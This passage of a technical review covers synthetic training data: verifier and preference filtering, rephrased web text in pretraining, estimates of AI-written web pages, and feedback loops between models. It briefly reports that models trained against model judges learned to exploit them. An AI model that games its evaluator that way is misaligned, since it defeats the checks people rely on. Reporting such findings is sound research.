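The two keywords had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and then an arbitrary number. Total collapse occurred even when the verifier initially passed very few wrong answers, so Egashira and colleagues conclude that measuring a verifier's average error rate in advance can't show whether it is safe to use.

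### Selection by human preference

People also filter generated data without intending to train a model. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, and the user's favourite is most likely to reach the web or a dataset. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied what happens when later models train on pictures chosen this way.

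They give every image x a reward r(x), and assume that a user picks it from K options with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large and each model trains only on the chosen images, the distribution after t rounds is

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

When users choose only the pictures they like, they steer later models much as developers do when they tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the two processes have solutions of the same mathematical form. The effect grows with each round of training. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected value of e^r, where r is an image's reward, rises to its maximum while its variance falls to zero. Eventually only the images with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

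Even a weak user preference can make a model's output much less varied if the model is repeatedly retrained on the images users choose. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, and users would choose a landscape over a portrait 60% of the time. If they choose from four random images, landscapes make up 58% of the chosen images after one round and 96% after ten. If half of every training set consists of the original real images, with equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, the share of landscapes settles at about 57%.

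Mixing in real data limits the narrowing but does not remove the bias. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, with such a mixture, the distance from the original distribution stays bounded and the reward stays above its starting level. They also relaxed Bertrand and colleagues' stability condition for loops without selection. The relaxed condition requires fewer than α/(2Lε) synthetic images per real image, provided that Lε is less than α. There is no limit if the network can represent the real data perfectly.

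*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested the curation of generated images on CIFAR-10. With ordinary curation, the generator produced more and more images of aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When attackers manipulated the curation, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

### Selection under accumulation

Kazdan and colleagues proved that accumulating data normally preserves nearly all the variance of a bell curve. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that biased selection removes this protection. In their model, each generation keeps only the synthetic samples closest to a target and adds them to all the earlier data. The mean moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though the real data stays in the training set.

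The variance of the pool falls as a power of the number of generations. If selection removes a share s of the variance from each new batch and the target is the true mean, adding batch i multiplies the pool's variance by 1 − s/i, where the real batch is batch 1. The table gives the results for large batches of equal size.

| Synthetic samples kept | Variance left with 10 batches | With 100 batches |
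|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| The closest 90% | 46% | 20% |
| The closest 50% | 15% | 2% |

Rejecting only the most extreme tenth of the samples thus removes more than half of the variance by the tenth batch. The rejected samples come from the tail, where someone designing a cautious filter would also expect to find mistakes.

Qiao and colleagues focus mainly on hospitals and banks that can't share their records. A hospital that checks synthetic patients against its own patients will reject realistic ones of a kind it rarely sees. The team therefore builds a common reference from several institutions without moving the raw data. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of diversity, while selecting data by comparing it with a single local reference failed on skewed data.

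### Where checks are reliable

Formal proofs come closest to the top row of the filtering table. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a generator that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still supply an entirely correct training set if it makes enough attempts. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what its writer meant. Proof checkers also accept unusual proofs as readily as common ones, so they don't narrow the data the way a preference for typical answers does.

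Program tests are a weaker check because they rarely cover every case. Suppose all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones pass the tests. If the generator writes a correct program 60% of the time, 97% of the programs that pass are correct, but if it succeeds only 1% of the time, that share falls to 17%. Models that judge other models' answers are even less reliable. Egashira and colleagues cite work in which such judges often accepted wrong answers. In one comparison on mathematics problems, model judges were more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers, but training against them gave worse results because the models being trained learned to exploit them.

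Developers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards most where checking is relatively simple. Egashira and colleagues describe it as one of the key techniques behind rapid progress in mathematical reasoning and programming. Their description is consistent with the arithmetic of filtering, but it is not a measured comparison with progress in other fields.

Open-ended writing has no correct answer to check against. Yi and colleagues call a single score for such text inherently subjective, and their theorem implies that repeated filtering would move a model towards the taste of whoever sets the score. Developers have begun to use rubrics, which divide a judgement into separate criteria. A rubric can reliably catch a missing argument or an ignored instruction, but a model can meet every criterion and still write badly.

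## Pretraining on web text rewritten by models

Most web text has no correct answer that a verifier could check. Developers who want more of it usually have a model rewrite an existing page, for example as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers, which researchers call rephrasing. Several open models have trained on large amounts of rephrased text, and controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 find that it helps when developers mix it with natural text. Training on textbooks that a model wrote largely from memory has produced worse results.

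### Where the content comes from

A rephraser takes its content from a page, so the probability that a text y enters a rephrased dataset is

p(y) = Σₓ p(x) · G(y | x)

where x is a real page, p(x) is the chance of picking that page, and G(y | x) is the probability that the generator turns it into y. In free generation, x is only a topic or a short instruction, and the rest must come from what the generator has memorised.

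Rephrasing existing pages can preserve much more of the tail than generating pages from memory. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a million. A generator that has learned this frequency perfectly and writes a million pages still has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, and one that never learned the fact always omits it. A rephraser that goes through the million pages once and keeps nine tenths of such details has a 10% chance of omitting it, whether or not it had learned the fact beforehand. The error floor caused by a generator's truncated tail therefore doesn't carry over directly to rephrasing.

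*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study by Kang and colleagues at Meta, includes samples of web text rewritten as articles and as questions and answers. One source page advertises a cooling part for a Porsche 911. The article version keeps the advert's figures for the cooling area and adds that the part is an ideal choice. The question-and-answer version introduces an error. Its question is about the cooling area of the standard part, but its answer, "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", describes the advertised part.

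For the textbooks, the generator first turned a page into an outline of ten chapters and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline covers a baseball team's spring training, including injuries and prospects. Any detail missing from an outline had to come from what the generator, a model with 7 billion parameters, had already learned.

Rephrasing loses some content too, because rewritten text is usually shorter. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), pages averaging 1,243 tokens became Wikipedia-style articles averaging 708, partly because of a 1,024-token cap. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, reports that rephrasing reduced 84 billion tokens to 73 billion and suggests that the generator left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational passages. Leaving out colloquial text gives a model less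 chance to learn it.

### Rephrased pages against generated textbooks

Kang and colleagues took their natural text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without filtering it for quality. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated all the main synthetic datasets: Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, and textbooks. The team trained models on natural text alone, on each synthetic type alone, and on mixtures in which one third or two thirds of the text was synthetic. They measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 collections of English text, such as books, patents and medical papers.

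They then fitted scaling laws to the losses and extended the curves far beyond the runs.

| | Range of actual runs | Test of the fitted curve | Extrapolated to |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data, 1 billion parameters | 1 to 200 billion tokens | Off by 0.41% at 200 billion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| Larger models, 50 billion tokens | 100 million to 3 billion parameters | Off by 0.30% at 3 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |

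In tests, the curves worked for a dataset twice as large as any used in the fit, or a model one and a half times as large. But the extrapolations go 40 times beyond the largest dataset and more than 130 times beyond the largest model.

In the paper's main result, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. The paper gives this range only for "larger data budgets", so it is unclear how much of the range comes from actual runs. The comparison also favors rephrasing because the natural text was unfiltered. A rephraser cleans up menus, broken sentences and advertising, so a developer who had already filtered the pages would gain less.

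Rephrased text alone did no better than natural text, and the fitted curves predict that it would do worse in larger models. Mixtures with one third and two thirds rephrased text performed about the same as the amount of data grew, but the two-thirds mixture looked slightly worse as model size grew. Kang and colleagues conclude that synthetic text works less well when scaling up the model than when scaling up the dataset.

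To find the best share more precisely, they trained about 400 more models with up to a billion parameters. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was consistently about 30%. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. The 30% figure is approximate because this search tested shares of 20% and 50% but none in between.

The paper's abstract mentions over 1,000 models and 100,000 GPU hours, while its methods section mentions about 600 models and 70,000 hours. The methods section may count only the main runs, since the search for the best share and a separate test of generators added about 600 models.

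### Did the textbooks cause collapse?

Training on synthetic textbooks alone, or on a mixture with two thirds textbooks, gave a notably higher loss than training on natural text. Kang and colleagues say that work on model collapse predicts this pattern, but the way the increase in loss changed with scale does not match the theory well.

In the regression model of *Strong Model Collapse*, synthetic data can help when data are scarce but hurt as the dataset grows. In the Meta experiments, by contrast, the textbooks did the most harm when data were scarce. A mixture that was one-third textbooks performed worse than natural text at first but overtook it after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

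A simpler explanation is that the textbooks cover a narrow range of styles, while the test covers many. A model trained on only a billion tokens is still learning what ordinary text looks like, and the textbooks replace some of the natural text it could learn from. Once it has trained on enough natural text, the textbooks do less harm. The generator's errors could still put a floor on the loss at much larger scales, which the runs didn't test.

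The fitted formula estimates this floor as the constant E. The estimate was lower for nearly every dataset containing synthetic text than for natural text alone, and Kang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the theory. But the estimate was also lower for textbooks alone, even though models trained on them did notably worse in practice. Because the estimates reverse the measured order in this case, they are weak evidence of what would happen with unlimited data.

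### Which formats help

"Rephrasing" covers anything from light editing to turning a page into a maths problem. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared these options for the AI company Hugging Face, generating over a trillion tokens. In the standard test, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote educational pages from the web dataset FineWeb. A new model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The new model's score was its average over 12 benchmarks.

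| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half maths problems with worked solutions | 15.31 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| Half summaries | 13.01 |
| Half textbook-like passages of extracted facts | 11.81 |
| DCLM, a filtered web dataset, alone | 13.77 |
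| FineWeb's most educational pages alone | 11.82 |
| FineWeb's least educational pages alone | 8.83 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that only a few formats beat good web text, using DCLM as their baseline. However, the generator rewrote pages from FineWeb, not DCLM, and Wikipedia-style rewrites and summaries also helped when compared with the FineWeb pages alone. The choice of web pages matters too. The worst and best natural datasets in the table differ by 4.9 points, far more than any format gained over DCLM.

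Some of the gain comes from the formats' resemblance to the tests. The benchmarks include maths word problems and questions about tables and short passages. With a different generator, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the overall average. All four of the new formats (maths, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials) did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the quality of training data with its resemblance to a benchmark.

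Adding original pages restored much of the lost common-sense performance. Without them, the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32, below that of DCLM. The score for maths problems barely changed, from 15.31 with original pages to 15.20 without them.

When the team varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the baseline, and scores peaked between 60% and 80%, well above the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of measure. Test loss measures how well a model predicts natural text, so training on natural text improves it more, whereas training on questions is better preparation for a benchmark made of questions. A developer who optimised only for the benchmark could therefore use twice as much synthetic text as one who optimised only for test loss.

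Rephrasing also made poor pages useful. Replacing half of the educational pages with rewritten versions of the least educational ones raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. *From Data to Device* reports a similar result for German, where models trained only on rewritten lower-quality text matched models trained on higher-quality original text.

The team used these findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four new formats. Tables were the best format, with an average score of 17.18.

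### A commercial recipe

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, present BeyondWeb, a method that rephrases web pages in many styles and formats. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation. The paper only outlines the method, so outsiders can't easily repeat its main result.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic text from BeyondWeb, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks. The same model averaged 56.6% when trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, and 61.1% when the synthetic text came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. With BeyondWeb, the model reached the final score of the RedPajama version after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times faster. But BeyondWeb rewrote selected pages from DCLM, so the speed-up combines the effects of better pages and better rewriting.

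Smaller experiments in the same paper separate the two. In these experiments, a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, half of which were always high-quality web text.

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same pages again | 45.5% |
| Other, lower-quality pages | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the same pages | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
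| Rephrased lower-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rephrased versions of the same pages | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Adding rephrased versions of pages already in the training data gained 3.7 points over training on those pages twice. In another test, training on 20 billion tokens of distinct natural text gained 0.7 points over repeating 10 billion tokens. New wording therefore helped more on these benchmarks than new pages. The generator may have contributed some knowledge, since it had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues raise this concern about a test in which a model continued pages instead of rewriting them, and it also applies to rewriting, though less strongly.

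The summaries nearly matched Cosmopedia, although an 8-billion-parameter model produced them from a one-line prompt, while Cosmopedia required a much larger model and a curated list of topics. Much of the benefit of free generation may therefore come from condensing information, which a model can also do when rephrasing an existing web page.

The gain from rewritten text seems to come only partly from its similarity to the test format. Many benchmarks consist of questions, while less than 4% of RedPajama is conversational. Raising the share of natural conversations to 50% improved accuracy by 0.9 points, and most of that improvement had appeared by the time the share reached 20%.

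Variety mattered more in longer runs. Models trained with a single question-and-answer format improved quickly and then lost much of their lead over plain web text, while BeyondWeb kept its lead for up to a trillion tokens. The longest comparison puts Cosmopedia at a disadvantage because it has only 27 billion tokens, so it had to be repeated about 15 times to supply 40% of a trillion tokens.

### Small generators and larger students

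Distillation usually goes from a larger model to a smaller one, but a smaller model can also rephrase training text for a larger one. Niklaus and colleagues' 6.2-billion-parameter model scored 16.85 when trained on rewrites from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and 16.69 when trained on those from the 27-billion-parameter version. Only the smallest generator, with 270 million parameters, was clearly too weak, and its rewrites led to a score of 14.39.

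Other teams also found that larger generators soon stop helping, but they disagree about the size at which this happens.

| Study | Generators compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better, and worse for Wikipedia-style text |
| Maini and colleagues | Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion | 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
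| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3 with 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 13.80, 15.31, 15.06, 14.68 and 14.76 |

The difficulty of the prompt probably accounts for some of the disagreement. For one prompt that required planning before rewriting, Niklaus and colleagues got better results from a 4-billion-parameter generator than from a 1-billion-parameter one. The models also come from different families, and a model from one family may write better than a model of the same size from another. Many of the differences above a billion parameters are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was up to about half a point. The finding that larger generators bring no benefit therefore applies to simple prompts and these benchmarks, not to every kind of rewriting.

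A small generator can help because it only needs to understand the page it is rewriting, without having learned the subject well enough to write about it from memory. The larger student model still learns the facts from the page, but in a form that is easier to learn. A question placed directly before its answer forces the student to connect the two, and a worked solution spells out steps that the page left implicit. Wording the same fact in several ways also makes it harder for the student to succeed by memorising a sentence.

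Some of this restructuring needs no language model. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an ordinary program added questions and answers to web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs. The answers are always correct and contain only information already on the page, but they show the student model a computation it would otherwise have to work out.

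A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how useful its rephrased text was for training. Of four generators that Maini and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score and produced the best training data, though all four were within a point of one another. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from SmolLM2 1.7B, which completed only 68% of its maths problems, while Qwen3 1.7B completed all of them but produced worse data.

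They blame what they call template collapse. Of 1,000 texts from Qwen3, 115 began with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Across several model families, more rigid formatting correlated weakly with lower scores (−0.29). SmolLM2 had another advantage because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks.

### Synthetic text in released models

By mid-2025, rephrasing had moved from experiments into very large training runs. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), Moonshot rewrote factual text up to twice instead of repeating the same sentences. It rewrote long documents in pieces, giving the rephraser each piece along with the rewritten version of the previous one. An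 online summary, *kimi K2*, reports 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when the model was trained on ten rewrites of the text, compared with 23.8% when it was trained on the original repeatedly.

Other developers turned to rephrasing for the same reason. The developers of two coding models had about 27 trillion distinct tokens but trained on more than 30 trillion. Their *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "excessive repetition" in the most valuable parts of an early dataset. They addressed the repetition by loosening their filters and rephrasing text on a large scale.

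The amount of synthetic text used in pretraining has grown quickly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, generated for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters. DatologyAI produced the synthetic tokens with methods that build on BeyondWeb. The full mixture had 20 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic text went into it, at least 40% of the mixture was synthetic. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from this mixture.

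*K2-Horizon* used even more synthetic tokens, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion in its training set. Some of these are rephrased web text that Nvidia had already published. The team also generated solutions to 250 million maths problems and 259 million programming tasks. For another 3.2 trillion tokens, a model wrote texts such as legal memoranda and project plans, each based on a question and eight retrieved web documents. This method falls between rephrasing and free generation, since the facts come from real pages and the model combines them.

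The team generated 1.1 billion such texts from about 6 million questions, an average of nearly 190 per question, so repetition was a danger. They checked for it by measuring how well the texts compress, since repetitive data compresses to a smaller size. An early version generated without retrieved documents compressed much better than natural text, and the final version was close to natural text in how well it compressed. Compression catches repeated phrases but can miss the same idea in different words.

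The team did not check most of this data. They argue that a maths solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would reduce variety. This argument works for occasional mistakes, which other solutions can correct, but less well for errors that a generator makes every time. Before the team removed the phrase, 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", a harmless example of how common such repetition can be.

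The team also had to decide how much maths and instruction-style text to include in the mixture. In trials with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture with more of both averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 36.6 for one with more web text. But scaling laws predicted that the mixture with more web text would do better at 31 billion parameters, scoring 57.4 against 55.1, so the team chose that one. The prediction was for a model 20 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and a dataset about 340 times the size of the largest. The report includes no large model trained on the rejected mixture, so the predicted reversal is unconfirmed. The web text also included rephrased pages, so the result does not show that natural text is better than synthetic text.

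These models show that a model can train on trillions of synthetic tokens and perform well. Their success does not show how much the synthetic text contributed, because the reports do not compare each large model with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

### One round of rewriting

In all the controlled studies, an existing model rewrites real pages, a new model trains on the result, and the experiment ends. Kang and colleagues state that they did not investigate what happens over several generations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the feedback loop, in which the new model would rewrite pages to train its successor.

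Released models have already been trained on text from longer chains of models. For *K2-Horizon*, Qwen3-32B solved maths problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the solutions as study guides and dialogues totalling about 2 trillion tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating data with both the developers' own models and stronger open ones. If a generator was itself trained on synthetic text, its rewrites are the product of more than one round of generation.

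Developers also reuse each other's datasets. About 70% of the training data in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, and *K2-Horizon* uses parts of the same collection. About three quarters of the Nemotron web text in *K2-Horizon* is synthetic. If the models that generated this text made a systematic error, several model families could learn it, and combining data from those families later would not average it out.

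Over many rounds of rewriting, the loss of detail depends on whether each round starts from the original page or from the previous rewrite. Suppose again that a rewrite keeps nine tenths of the rare details on a page. If each round starts from the previous rewrite, only 35% of those details survive ten rounds. Starting from the original every time keeps 90% in each version, regardless of the number of rounds. If different versions also omitted different details, most details would remain somewhere in the accumulated data.

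*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a loop of this safer kind. A model trains on a limited set of human-written documents and existing rewrites until it stops improving. The researchers then adjust the generator to produce text the model can still learn from, and the process repeats. They reward the generator for staying faithful to the source document, so rewrites remain tied to human text even in later rounds. The reward protects against only those omissions that the faithfulness test can detect.

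## The public web after ChatGPT

Developers who rephrase web pages choose the source text and the generator. They have much less control over text that other people write with chatbots and publish, which web crawls also collect. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that 10% of a random sample of English-language pages from July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

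### Counting AI-written pages

The study comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. The team took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the first from January 2021, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). They counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the figures include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited.

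The 35% figure is based on far fewer pages than the 10% figure. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. The July sample therefore has at most about 1,500 dated pages, and some of those are older than ChatGPT. Dated pages are also not a random sample of the web. If they were, the two figures would imply that only about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were published after ChatGPT's release. If the true fraction is higher, newer pages without a date contain less AI text than those with one.

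*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026). Graphite, a digital marketing agency, ran three detectors on more than 55,000 articles. It found that 36% of new articles were written mostly by AI a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, and that the share then levelled off, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

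| What the researchers counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| All pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| New articles of at least 100 words | Early 2026 | About 50% |

The two 35% figures agree partly by coincidence. One describes new websites at a single point in time, while Pew's covers almost four years of pages, including many from early 2023, when AI text was still rare. The share among the newest pages in Pew's sample must therefore be above 35%.

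Graphite found that the AI share plateaued from about January 2025, but in Pew's data the share on .com sites rose from 5.5% in early 2025 to 9.4% in 2026. Both findings can be right because a crawl mixes old pages with new ones, so its AI share keeps rising as new pages accumulate, even if the share among new pages stays the same.

AI text is also unevenly spread. In 2026 the share was 4.6% on .org sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The .gov figure comes from only five pages, and the detector mistakenly flags roughly 1% of human writing as AI.

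### How detectors work

Many detectors rely on the fact that language models assign unusually high probability to text from other language models. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) describes several detectors. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much its probability falls. Almost any change to a model's own text makes it less probable, while changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. Binoculars compares a passage's perplexity under two closely related models, which corrects for passages that are surprising only because of their subject. Open Pangram is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that has learned to recognise patterns in word choice and sentence structure.

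Decoding methods such as beam search and low-temperature sampling favour probable text, which speeds up collapse but also makes the output easier to detect.

Nobody knows who really wrote each page on the web, but pages from before ChatGPT give an estimate of one kind of error. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of them, and Pew treats these as probable mistakes. If the detector flags a share f of human pages and a share h of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

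true share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f)

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged share of 10% means that 9.1% of pages contain AI text if the detector catches all of them, and 11.4% if it catches 80%. For the dated pages, the corresponding shares would be 34% and 43%. The main uncertainty is how much AI text the detector misses, which cannot be measured using old pages.

Results for individual pages are less reliable. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. Most of that agreement was on pages that both classified as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two detectors flagged the same number of pages, these numbers imply that a page flagged by one had about a 63% chance of being flagged by the other. A developer who deleted every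 flagged page would lose some human writing and keep some AI text.

Myakala and colleagues avoid judging single pages by scoring a whole collection, so that many of the errors average out. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about the probability of each text. Models disagree less about generated text. The score is

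s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f lists the three measurements, μ is their average in text known to be human, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A high score means that the collection differs from human text by more than ordinary variation would explain.

Legal, clinical and programming text can trigger false alarms because it is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, although better calibration brought the rate close to its target. The method also discards the most extreme documents before averaging. This could hide the signal when only a small share of a collection is synthetic, as on the web as a whole, where the share is about a tenth.

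### From pages to training tokens

A language model trains on tokens that have passed a developer's filters, so the share of AI pages in a crawl can differ greatly from the share of AI text in a training set. The conversion is simplest in odds:

odds for a token = odds for a page · relative length · relative chance of passing the filters

If 10% of web pages are AI-written, and those pages are half as long as human-written ones and half as likely to pass the filters, AI text makes up 2.7% of the tokens left after filtering. If they are equally long but twice as likely to pass, it makes up 18%. The second case is possible because filters often select for fluent, well-organised text, which chatbots write easily.

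Developers also add books, code and older crawls, which reduces the share of recent web pages in the training data. But they may filter less strictly as models grow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that large models can use lower-quality text, and that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

For some open models, the AI text that web crawls pick up by accident is probably less important than the synthetic text developers add on purpose. *K2-Horizon* describes a training set in which about 45% of the tokens were deliberately generated. Developers can inspect and change this synthetic text, but the AI text in a crawl comes from unknown models and prompts.

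### Models that learn from each other

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, point out that most research on collapse studies a model trained on its own output, whereas the web contains the output of many models. They reviewed the documentation of well-known language models and found that the training sets overlapped heavily. Many included Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers also tended to reuse old data and add new web text with each version. Vu and colleagues consider the fixed budget the most realistic of the three regimes.

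Another model's output can contain information that a developer's own data lacks. To test this, the team fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350M, a small Meta model. Each copy had a private dataset of science questions, school maths problems or school science questions. Over 15 generations, the models trained on different mixtures of their private data, a shared collection of books, and a pool of text that all three had generated.

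Without the pool, each model did worse on the others' subjects. One model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the specialist's loss was about 2. When half of the training data came from the pool, the first model's loss fell to about 2. The models benefited from each other's private data without being trained on it directly, but their performance became alike.

A simple calculation shows how the benefit and the loss of variety are connected. Suppose four developers each estimate the same average from their own private sample. In every generation, each developer gives weight α to a shared synthetic pool and weight 1 − α to the private sample. The pool is as large as the four private samples combined, and each generation replaces it. The table gives the long-run results.

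| Weight on the shared pool | Squared error, relative to working alone | Difference between models that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.32 | 10% |
| 100% | Unlimited | None |

Some sharing helps because the private samples contain different random errors, which partly cancel when pooled. With too much sharing, noise from earlier generations builds up faster than the private data can correct it. Vu and colleagues found the same pattern in their theory for linear regression, where small to moderate shares of synthetic data helped most when the developers' data differed most.

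The shrinking difference between the models is harmless if they are all meant to learn the same thing, but it becomes a loss if only one developer's data describe a particular dialect or local custom, because every model moves towards the average of the group.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this happens on the real web. The models generated the pool from prompts in the private datasets, so it was full of relevant material. All three models started from the same base model. Two models with the same loss on a task can still give different answers, so similar losses don't prove that the text had become uniform.

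### Paths from an unstable source

Many models learn from only some of the others. A student model may train only on one teacher's output, and language or licensing can limit which data a developer uses. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) therefore represent models as points in a network. An arrow runs from one model to another when the second trains on the first's output. Real data sources and models that are no longer updated have no incoming arrows.

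In each round, every learning model trains on new data from the models and sources that point to it. Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly large compared with the error from training on the same amount of real data. They proved for linear regression, and for a wider class of statistical methods in the limit of large samples, that the arrows alone decide which models collapse:

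1. Find the learning models that no chain of arrows connects to a real data source or a frozen model. These are unstable and collapse.
2. Every model that can be reached from an unstable one also collapses.
3. All the others avoid collapse, even if they train only on synthetic data.

In one example, three models train on each other's output and receive no real data. A fourth trains on real data mixed with output from one of the three, and it collapses too, even if most of its data are real. In another example, adding a single arrow to the diagram turns a frozen model into a learning one, and every model that depends on it collapses.

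The finding that a fixed share of real data keeps a loop stable applies to a model training on its own output, which passes its corrections back into the loop. Here, the fourth model's corrections never reach the closed group, whose error keeps growing. If that error increases by e each round and the group supplies a share p of the fourth model's data, the group's error adds about p² · t · e to the fourth model's error after t rounds.

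The damage can take a long time to appear. With a share of 10%, the added error takes 100 rounds to reach e, and with a share of 1% it takes 10,000. The result also assumes that the unstable group never receives any real data. If even one of the three models received some, the error of all four would stay bounded. Most web-trained models receive at least some human text, so the theorem gives little reason to expect their error to grow without limit, though it doesn't rule out a large but bounded error.

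### One large model or many small ones

Several different models might degrade more slowly than one if they can correct each other's errors. Hodel and West (2025) tested this with OPT-125M and GPT-2 in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They split part of WikiText-2 equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and fine-tuned each on its share. The models then generated text by beam search, and Hodel and West shuffled all the text together and divided it equally for the next round. The total amount of data stayed the same.

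A single model had the lowest perplexity on real text at first, because it trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, and the best number of models rose over longer periods. With a larger OPT model, a single model collapsed more severely and using several models helped more. Adding 10% real data or sampling at various temperatures reduced the damage, but using more models still helped.

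Hodel and West attribute this to diversity, but the design also changes how much each model trains. With 16 models, each trains on a sixteenth of the text in every round and takes far fewer training steps. Every model continues from its previous weights, so one that trains less on poor synthetic text moves less from its original state. The group of 16 began with a high perplexity and improved over the rounds, as one would expect from models that had barely begun to learn the task. Giving all the models the same number of training steps would help to separate the two explanations.

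Competing companies also train their models on much the same web pages, rather than on separate, random parts of a dataset. Adding another company's model might therefore contribute less diversity than adding one trained on a separate part of WikiText-2.

### What the pretraining record shows

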